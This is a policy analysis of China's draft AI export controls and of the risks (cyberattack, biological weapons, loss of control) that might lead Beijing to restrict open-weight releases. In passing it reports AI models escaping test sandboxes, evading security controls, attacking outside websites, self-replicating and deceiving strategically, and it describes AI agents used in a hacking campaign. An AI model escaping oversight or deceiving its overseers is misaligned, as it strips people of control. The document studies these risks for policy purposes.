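Announcement 48 proposes 40 additions to the export catalogue. The additions are still a draft, so nobody needs a licence under them yet. In the meantime, the announcement requires companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, a duty that has applied since 16 October 2026.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final version appears to have been published since then. Akin still described the additions as a proposal on 20 November, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December.

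MOFCOM explained the registration duty in a set of answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published in full. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October count too. They have to register before they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license technology held in China for use abroad;
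- let a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of such technology;
- do anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

None of these mentions putting weights on a public website. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second item, and an open-weight licence licenses the weights to everyone. ChinaTalk notes that exporters must also describe the circumstances of any export made without a contract, a requirement that may be meant to cover open-sourcing. A cautious developer would therefore register an open release, at least if the model is on the list.

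Registration would not require exporters to get a permit. MOFCOM said it wanted to learn what exporters were planning and to guard against potential risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

The duty gives officials advance notice. When they let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 in July, it wasn't clear that anyone in government had looked at the model first. With the duty in place, the ministry should at least know that a model of that size is coming, and officials could privately call the developer and ask it to hold the model back. They might still not know what the model can do. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), exporters mainly report the sender, the recipient, the destination country, what is being exported, its intended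 use and its approximate price. That list suits a sale better than a free download, and it doesn't mention test results for dangerous capabilities.

### The AI entries

The draft has 23 AI entries. Six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. Akin's summary groups them roughly as follows:

| Technology | Proposed rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of large models, including weights | Licence | The model meets any one of three tests, explained below |
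| Models that provide services after training on China's "important data" | Licence | Always, apart from two exceptions |
| Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Ban | Always |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Performance reaches set benchmarks |
| AI that generates malicious code, adapts it and hides it from defences | Ban | Performance reaches set thresholds and the technology can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
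| Agent technology for planning, tool use, cooperation between agents and game-theoretic decisions | Licence | Performance reaches set thresholds |
| High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence | Ban | Use in those settings |
| Systems that verify whether content is fake, used against risks from cross-border transfers of China's data | Ban | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
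| Other deepfake detection; hiding information in images and video | Licence | At least 98% accuracy and recall for detection; high performance for hiding information |
| Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages | Licence | Performance reaches set thresholds |
| Design of certain AI chips and memory chips | Licence | Certain designs |
| Technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence | Performance reaches set thresholds |

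The data entries could apply to a model that is neither large nor highly ranked. Colville says core data is information whose leak could do "particularly serious" harm to political security, the economy, social order or the public interest. Important data is a lower and much wider category. A developer that trained a model on important data would need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if the data stayed in China.

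Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if four conditions are met: important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, it hasn't substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned, it doesn't reappear in the model's answers, and the developer has taken the necessary security measures. In a training set of 40 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 40 billion tokens, or about 400,000 books at 100,000 tokens each.

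Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat model size and training on important data as separate entries, and warn that a developer who qualifies for a data exception may still need a licence because of the model's size. A two-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would therefore need one. Early news reports could give the impression that the size limit applies only to models trained on important data; the Straits Times, for example, described the two conditions together.

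The agent entry may also cover more than its name suggests. Developers now train models to plan tasks and use tools, so much of what makes a good agent is in the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that whether a product falls under the entry depends on its measured performance, such as how often it completes a task and how well it can operate other systems, and not merely on whether it works as an agent.

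### Three ways to count as a frontier model

Most open-weight flagships would come under the entry on core technology. It covers weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods that speed up training or inference, which means running the finished model. The entry applies if a model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations.
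- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

ChinaTalk traces the compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The same number appears in the January 2025 US rule on exporting weights and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

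By Epoch AI's figures, four Chinese models do meet the size test: Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A model this large can still take relatively little computing to train if it uses a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters.

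A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model the size of Kimi K3 had 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. If all two trillion parameters were active for every token, it would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold.

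A developer training on 40 trillion tokens would need a model with more than 400 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they will probably reach the size threshold well before the compute threshold. ChinaTalk points out that a lab could avoid the size threshold by keeping its models just below two trillion parameters. But competition is pushing labs toward larger models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it plans models with five to ten trillion. Within a generation or two, the size threshold could cover most Chinese flagship models.

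The ranking test is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, the ministries' note includes rankings by major testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". It doesn't name the rankings. A model could apparently qualify by making the top ten on any one of these measures.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would qualify if officials counted usage on OpenRouter, where it ranked first in October. Colville thinks they might, because Xinhua and People's Daily already cite OpenRouter as a sign of Chinese models' popularity abroad. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run faster and more cheaply. Colville suggests that DeepInfer could count as core technology of a top-ten model because it speeds up inference for V4.1 Flash.

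The phrase "at the time of export" could also make the rules treat the same model differently depending on when its weights are published. A model whose weights come out on launch day has no usage figures yet, and perhaps no public ranking. If the company sold API access for a month first, the model might already be in the top ten when the weights came out.

### One model, five ways abroad

The new rules would not apply to Kimi K3. Moonshot published its weights in July, and according to IT之家, the announcement excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. But suppose Moonshot trains a successor with more than two trillion parameters and the draft takes effect unchanged.

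MOFCOM said that a company doesn't export a model's technology by offering access to it through an API, an app, a website or software sold as an online service. Moonshot wouldn't need a licence to offer that access, although Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that it might if it also gave customers controlled technical files.

MOFCOM also excluded "lightweight" versions that run locally on a user's device, but didn't define "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal take the term to mean smaller models for phones and laptops, and advise companies not to rely on the label. Colville thinks the exclusion might cover "all-in-one" servers, which would make it a much larger exception.

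If Moonshot hosted its weights on its own cloud abroad, they would leave China, so this would be an export even though Moonshot kept control of them. MOFCOM regards the risk as relatively controllable and says automatic licences can apply.

If a bank in Frankfurt bought the weights to run on its own servers, so that its data never left the building, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, even if it kept all the intellectual property. Moonshot would presumably need the same licence to let an American cloud company host the model before it was published.

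Moonshot would need an automatic licence to release the weights openly. The exclusion for public technology wouldn't cover the release, because it applies only to technology that is already public. If publishing were also exempt, the ministries would have had no reason to offer automatic licences for open source. Once Moonshot had published the weights, the exclusion would apply and anyone could pass them on.

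So Moonshot would face closer scrutiny for selling the weights to one bank than for releasing them to everyone. If the ministry was slow to approve the sale, the company could publish the model and let the bank download it. The arrangement makes little sense as protection against misuse, because a bank with a contract is a much safer recipient than anyone with internet access. It also makes little sense as a way to keep technology from foreigners. Most likely, the ministries had to accommodate open source because the leadership had endorsed it.

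The draft rules may allow less openness than researchers are used to. MOFCOM's examples of exports that would get easier treatment include open-sourcing, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards, but not new academic papers. A Moonshot engineer who published an unreleased training method for the model might therefore be exporting core technology. The list ends with "and other circumstances", so the final rules could settle this either way.

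### Whether officials could refuse an automatic licence

Officials may not have to grant an automatic licence, despite the name. MOFCOM said that the easier treatment would "basically" (基本) let companies export as soon as they report, but the English version in Global Times left out "basically". Akin is more cautious, saying that such measures "may be available" and that the ministry hasn't released all the details.

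China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Colville compares them with automatic licences for goods, which the Foreign Trade Law allows when the government wants to monitor trade. China has used the goods licences for imports since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A similar wait would inconvenience an AI lab but would hardly prevent a release. Colville expects open-sourcing to continue much as before, with officials more interested in monitoring releases than in obstructing them.

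MOFCOM has not published whether it could refuse an application. It may not need to, because it could delay the application or ask for more information. It could also decide that a release doesn't count as open source. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for instance, wouldn't meet a strict definition because it sets conditions for large commercial users. Colville recalls that after China announced rare-earth controls in April 2025, the ministry crippled world supply by processing applications slowly. Those applications were for ordinary licences, but they show that a ministry can severely restrict exports without formally refusing them. Colville concludes that MOFCOM and the science ministry could use the new system to "delay, block, or channel" releases of China's best open technology.

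Only one public report so far describes how officials treat open releases under the announcement. On the evening of 22 October, the state television account Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered without trouble and completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. IT之家 reported the post the next day. The post appeared six days after the announcement, so the companies can't have waited longer than that.

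The account didn't say what they had released. In DeepSeek's case it may have been DeepInfer, which came out on 20 October, although no source makes the connection. If it was, DeepSeek thought it safer to register supporting software than to argue that the list didn't cover it.

These two cases are encouraging for open releases, but they are weak evidence about licences. The companies registered exports that officials had no new power to refuse. A state media account also chose the examples when Beijing wanted to reassure foreign users, and it would have had little reason to publicise a company whose registration had run into trouble. A better test would be how officials handle an automatic licence for a model that worries someone in the security services, which can't happen until the catalogue is final.

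### When a general model can write malware

The draft would do most to stop an open release if officials decided that the model fell under a ban, because no licence, automatic or ordinary, would then be available. Companies can avoid the bans on core data and military agents, at least if they know what is in their training data. The ban on malicious code is harder to avoid, because a model that is good at programming can usually be used to write malware.

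Colville's summary of the entry lists high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (sealed environments for testing software) and self-replication. Researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had got past a UK government sandbox, so a leading open model might already meet part of the description. The entry could cover many strong general models if one of these skills were enough, but might cover very few if a model had to show all of them.

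There are good reasons to read the draft narrowly. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly for use in sensitive settings, which isn't true of a general coding assistant. The draft also treats vulnerability discovery separately and would require only a licence for it, presumably because defenders need the same skill to find and fix flaws. A general model with strong cyber abilities fits better in that category, and its developer could then get an automatic licence for an open release. MOFCOM also says the controls are precise and limited.

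But the law firm also tells companies to check what a system can do as well as what they designed it for, and not to rely only on its name or technical field. A bank's security team could use a model to find flaws, and a criminal could use the same weights to write working attacks. If a model met both descriptions, officials would have to choose between a licence and a ban, and nervous officials would probably choose the ban.

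Even an API might not be a safe alternative, because MOFCOM's assurance about APIs covers models in the restricted category but not banned technology. A developer that discovered banned skills in a model late in training might have to weaken them before release or keep the model in China.

The ban would also stop applying to a model once its weights were public, even if a company had broken the ban by publishing them. According to Akin, the exclusion for public technology applies to every AI entry, including the banned ones. The ministry could presumably still punish the company.

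### What the draft suggests about motive

Officials would probably base thresholds on harmful abilities if they mainly feared what AI could do, and on how advanced a model is compared with its rivals if they mainly wanted to keep technology at home. The draft's focus on foreigners is weak evidence of either motive. Officials worried about safety would probably want to limit dangerous models inside China as well, but an export catalogue can't do that, so MOFCOM would have written rules aimed at foreigners whatever its motive. Limits on Chinese users would have to come from other regulators.

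The thresholds are more revealing about the motive. Those for malicious code and vulnerability discovery fit a safety motive best, since both depend on what a system can do to other people's computers. The thresholds for escaping sandboxes and self-replication are close to what researchers test when they worry about loss of control. MOFCOM also justified the controls partly by the danger from "non-state actors", which suggests that staying ahead of OpenAI was not the only aim.

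Outside its AI entries, the draft also prohibits exporting certain methods of making pathogens more dangerous, and The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for other biotechnology don't apply to them. Yet none of the AI entries in Akin's list concerns biological or chemical weapons, so a small, unranked model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen might need no licence. This gap is surprising if fear of catastrophe drove the draft, because the Cyberspace Administration had warned of this risk in its safety framework a year earlier.

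The top-ten test fits the wish to keep technology at home. A developer might need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world, or the ten cheapest to train. If newer models pushed it to eleventh place, it could become exempt without becoming less capable. MOFCOM also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. Officials who feared misuse could defend exempting overtaken models, since there is less point in withholding a model when attackers can get ten better ones, but that doesn't explain why they would restrict a model for being safe.

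Computing power and size fit either motive because they roughly measure capability, and a more capable model is both more dangerous and more valuable. The entries on chip design and large clusters look much more like protection of industry. ChinaTalk groups them with the frontier-model entry, as controls mainly on intellectual property, and puts training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages under state security. The data entries fit neither motive well. They would keep Chinese secrets from leaving the country in a model, even one that was harmless and far behind its rivals.

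The solar entries show that citing national security does not rule out a commercial motive. MOFCOM cited national security for these 12 entries too, saying the technology has uses in space, defence and drones. But Chinese companies also lead the solar industry, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that solar would get the strictest treatment of the three sectors, with no exemptions or easier licensing. Similarly, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, comments that the battery technologies added in July 2025 showed China's confidence that it led the world in them.

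Some Chinese-language commentary is franker about this than the ministry. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, describes the listed technologies as China's "core family assets" (核心家底) and says that Beijing finally has something others want and can't easily get. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* said the catalogue was updated to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies.

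The retention motive doesn't easily explain the treatment of open releases, because a government that wanted to keep weights from foreigners wouldn't reserve its quickest procedure for companies that give them away. HK01's partial explanation is that Beijing mainly wants to stop buyers from taking whole technology platforms along with their ownership. The registration rules fit this, since they cover takeovers such as Meta's purchase of Manus. On this view, officials are protecting the companies and their methods, and can accept the release of finished weights.

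Beijing may also want to use access to unpublished models as a reward. MOFCOM promised more help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a member government might now find it easier to get a licence to run an unpublished model on its own servers. That promise depends on membership, whereas a safety rule might reasonably favour countries with secure data centres.

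Most entries in the draft therefore seem aimed at keeping technology in China, but the one most likely to stop an open release looks more like a safety measure. The frontier-model entry would cover most future flagships, but their developers could still publish them if automatic licences work as MOFCOM says. The ban on malicious-code technology might cover only a few models, but it would prevent their release entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has strong cyber abilities, would have been an obvious test case, but it came out on 5 November, while the ban was still a proposal.

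## Which capability or incident could lead Beijing to restrict openness

The October draft would give officials a formal way to stop a dangerous model, but they could probably already do that by calling the developer. So far they don't seem to have wanted to. Four AI capabilities might change their minds: helping people organise against the Party, breaking into computers, making biological weapons, and acting outside human control.

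Webster expects officials to curb releases only when risks they can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Officials might therefore tolerate a dangerous capability if they thought China could defend itself, or if attackers could already do much the same with public models.

### Domestic dissent

Open weights weaken the state's control over what a model will say. A company that runs a chatbot in China has to remove banned content, but someone with their own copy of the weights can retrain the model to discuss Tiananmen Square, and no company sees the conversation. This is an obvious danger to the Party, but published tests mostly measure how much a model still censors, not how useful it would be to a political organiser. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, for instance, treats censorship as a problem for DeepSeek's users.

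Webster doubts that dissent would lead Beijing to restrict open-weight models. He thinks officials are confident, "probably justifiably", that online surveillance would let them trace a large-scale attempt to mobilise people, whether or not it used AI. If discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the police, the Party would be in trouble even without AI.

A ban on new releases would also do little to help a government that feared uncensored models. Writing leaflets or planning a march doesn't take a frontier model, and small Chinese models that run on a laptop have been available for years.

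### Cyberattack

Webster thinks it is "entirely possible" that cyber threats to Chinese interests will push Beijing toward control. Open weights make these threats harder to manage because a developer can't cut off a gang that runs its own copy of the model.

Chinese officials already say their country is under cyberattack. In Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, a foreign ministry spokesperson accuses America's National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. An unnamed expert in the same article says another group broke into government contractors and, through them, large numbers of government office computers. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, but a government that makes them is unlikely to regard its own networks as safe.

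Webster draws the opposite lesson from China's weak defences. Chinese systems were vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs before language models existed, so a better model only changes how they are vulnerable. Washington can also use Mythos, so it doesn't need Moonshot to publish an equivalent. Open weights would most help criminals and governments that have no such model.

Attackers would need more than the model's weights. Webster points out that when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, a team of security experts with enormous computing power had been using it to look for flaws. He therefore asks whether any group has the skill, hardware and motive to attack China and lacks only a better model. His answer is "Maybe and maybe not". If such a group exists, Beijing has a strong reason to withhold the next model.

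A cyber disaster abroad could also hurt China's reputation. Webster compares the likely recriminations, "justified and otherwise", to those over Covid. That risk gives officials a reason to care about foreign victims, though probably a weaker one than an attack at home would.

### What government tests found

The American and British governments have tested the cyber abilities of several Chinese open models. CAISI, the US testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

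p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

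CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI belongs to the department that controls chip exports to China, but its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. The estimate covers all five fields, though, not just cyber, and CAISI's only cyber benchmark was a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated from a subset that V4 Pro could solve 32% of them, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

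Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at cyber alone in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks:** 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. They ranged from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each.
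- **Simulated networks:** attacks that a model has to plan and carry out by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse there than the headline range suggests, falling behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even at release.

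Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. The attacks were also cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the ExploitBench benchmark, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The best possible result is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. K3 never managed this, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

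K3 also attempted "The Last Ones" ten times and finished it once. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average on ExploitBench. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of AISI's work, gives earlier Claude models' results on the simulated network.

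| Model | Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 32% |
| Strongest US models when K3 was tested | 28.5 | 76% |

The institutes disabled the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. An attacker might find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses his requests or reports him.

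The institutes first published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. Officials in Beijing therefore had some warning about the model's cyber abilities, even if no Chinese agency had tested it. They let the release go ahead, which suggests that an open model that will help with attacks but is well behind the American frontier falls below their threshold for restricting a release.

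### When an open model might match Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests that a Chinese open model might match it between early August and early November 2026. Other estimates of the lag point to dates between October 2026 and April 2028.

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
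| Silicon Valley consensus, according to Webster | about 6 months | October 2026 |
| AISI, open models of 2025 on cyber | 6–10 months | October 2026–February 2027 |
| CAISI, V4 Pro across five fields | about 8 months | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek's founder, speaking to investors in May | 2 years | April 2028 |

Andrew Strait, an AISI official, gave a similar warning before the July results. He thought open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have cyber abilities like those of Mythos, according to Figueiredo (2026), *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

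K3 came out just before AISI's window opened and did not quite match Mythos Preview. It finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview. On average it got slightly further than Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, so its performance fits a lag of four to seven months.

The later models are harder to judge. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 5 November, two days before the window closed. But Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot scaled down K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, as Tencent did with Hy4, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship. If a Chinese lab did match Mythos this autumn, its public model might not show it, so the estimate could be correct about what the labs can build even if their published models fall short of it.

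The biggest of its other weaknesses is that AISI measured the lag behind models released before Mythos, which was an unusually large jump. Open models may fall much further behind Mythos than they were behind those earlier models, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the jump.

The range also comes from only two models, and V4 Pro's poor result on the simulated network would widen it. But the true lag may be shorter, because AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models. Most importantly, the estimate covers only when a capability might arrive, not whether Beijing would consider it too dangerous to publish.

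### Biological weapons

Someone with open weights could train away a model's refusals and ask for help with a pathogen in private, whereas a closed model's user would have to get past the refusals while the company could be watching. China would be as exposed as anyone, because a contagious disease released abroad could reach it within days. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, adds that attackers might target crops or livestock, and argues that Washington and Beijing both have an interest in preventing this. He bases his argument on what future models might do and includes no test results.

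AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that frontier models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. If open models are only months behind in biology too, some Chinese ones may be close to this level.

CAISI's results for V4 Pro give a little support to that guess. V4 Pro scored 74% on a test of expert scientific reasoning and 90% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 79% and 96% for GPT-5.5. Those gaps are much smaller than the one in hacking. But the tests cover general science, not weapons, and the strongest models' scores are bunched near the top. A model can also answer biology questions well without being able to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work.

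Instead of banning releases, Beijing could have developers keep key information out of the training data, as its safety framework already suggests. Webster thinks officials might decide such measures were enough. Leaving it out could do little commercial harm to China, since most customers want a model that writes code or answers emails, and hardly any would notice that it knew less about viruses. Even a serious scare about biology might therefore lead officials to set conditions on releases instead of stopping them.

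Some Chinese developers expect models' biological abilities to become dangerous soon. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where they could do harm.

### Acting beyond human control

An AI system acting on its own could start running on new computers more easily if its weights were already on public websites. It would need only a computer to run on, whereas a closed model would first have to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre.

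However, much of this danger arises before a model's weights are published. A model can misbehave inside the company that trains it, as American closed models did in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. Stopping Moonshot from publishing its weights wouldn't prevent an accident inside Moonshot. Regulators would need rules on testing and on agents' access to prevent one, and China is already drafting a standard for agents.

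Public tests provide more evidence on whether models can work alone than on whether they would ignore instructions. AISI's trends report finds that the best models complete software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, though it did not then attack other companies' websites.

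Webster has heard several Chinese experts argue that the Americans will run into such problems first. China could then block a release before its own models became as dangerous, or copy whatever fix worked and keep publishing. The summer's incidents fit the first half of this argument, since American companies reported the most serious ones. The second half assumes that a Chinese model will fail the same way an American one does, that the Americans will report what went wrong, and that Chinese officials will have several months to respond. AISI's results suggest that officials may have less time than they did in 2025.

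### Where Chinese researchers draw the line

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese research group Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sets a "yellow line" and a "red line" for each kind of risk. Under the framework, a model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

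The laboratory tested a range of leading models that same month. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or unsupervised AI research. Some reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said this needed more detailed study.

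These results are more than a year old, and the cyber result in particular may not hold for a model that can carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. The framework is also voluntary. Read literally, the yellow line should already have stopped some open releases, because a developer can't control who uses a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies kept releasing open models, so they evidently don't treat the yellow line as a ban on open releases.

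The government has no clear equivalent. Its safety framework grades risks but does not tie the highest grade to a ban on release, and the draft export ban on malicious-code AI covers only one of these dangers. If a Chinese model crossed the laboratory's red line for biology, officials would have no published rule for how to respond.

### DeepSeek and the attacks in 14 countries

Officials may respond to an incident more readily than to a test score, and hackers have already used a Chinese open-weight model in a large attack abroad. They ran the model through ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator types in a target and a goal, and ARTEX divides the job among several AI agents, which use ordinary hacking tools to look for weaknesses and exploit them. ARTEX has no language model of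 its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists among the targets foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike saw all of this activity come from a single ARTEX controller over 11 days.

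The extent of the damage is less certain. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told a reporter that the hackers had compromised about 140 of the targets. That number includes intrusions in which the company has only moderate confidence, and its written report confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations. A CrowdStrike executive said that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40. A human operator was still giving the agents instructions, in Chinese.

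ARTEX weakens one of Webster's reasons for expecting Beijing to wait. He argued in August that an attacker would need expertise and resources as well as a model. ARTEX supplies part of the expertise, and AISI's prices suggest the computing can be cheap. More groups probably lack only a better model now than when he wrote.

The attacks are weaker evidence against open weights in particular. If Vapor Panda reached DeepSeek through its API, the company could have cut the group off, and a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. The hackers could also have connected ARTEX to an American model, although they would have risked detection by its developer.

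### What Beijing did about the attacks

The ministries published the draft on 16 October, the day before the attacks began and almost two weeks before CrowdStrike reported them, so Beijing didn't write it in response to this campaign.

CrowdStrike had reported earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks and other financial companies, in which personal data on more than 67,000 people may have leaked. The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 8 October. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that she didn't know the specifics and that China opposes hacking, according to ABC Color's *China niega conocer ciberataque a bancos surcoreanos y pide cooperación en ciberseguridad* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules* describes her reply as a dismissal of the report and adds that she called for new international rules. The export draft came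 out eight days later, but its list of 40 technologies would have taken ministries more than a week to write.

MOFCOM continued to defend DeepSeek after the US Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on the company's products in civilian government agencies on 19 October. According to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), the ministry said Washington was stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry would find it awkward to say soon afterwards that DeepSeek's weights were too dangerous to publish.

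Beijing doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the report on the 14 countries. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro a week after the report came out. In early November the planning commission promised faster work on safety standards, but didn't link this to the attacks. ARTEX's developer took down the original page on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied the program, so it stayed in circulation. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a professional version. If the attacks had alarmed Beijing, it could easily have stopped a domestic company from selling the program.

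Officials may have pressed DeepSeek in private, and the cuts to K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities could be a sign of this. But there is no public sign that an attack on foreign ministries around the world stopped any open release.

### Why the attacker and the victim matter

Beijing is much less likely to restrict open weights over an attack if it denies that a Chinese group was responsible. CrowdStrike links Vapor Panda to China. If the group works for the state, Chinese intelligence may have benefited from the attacks, and a ban on open releases wouldn't keep the model from the group, because the government could get the weights privately.

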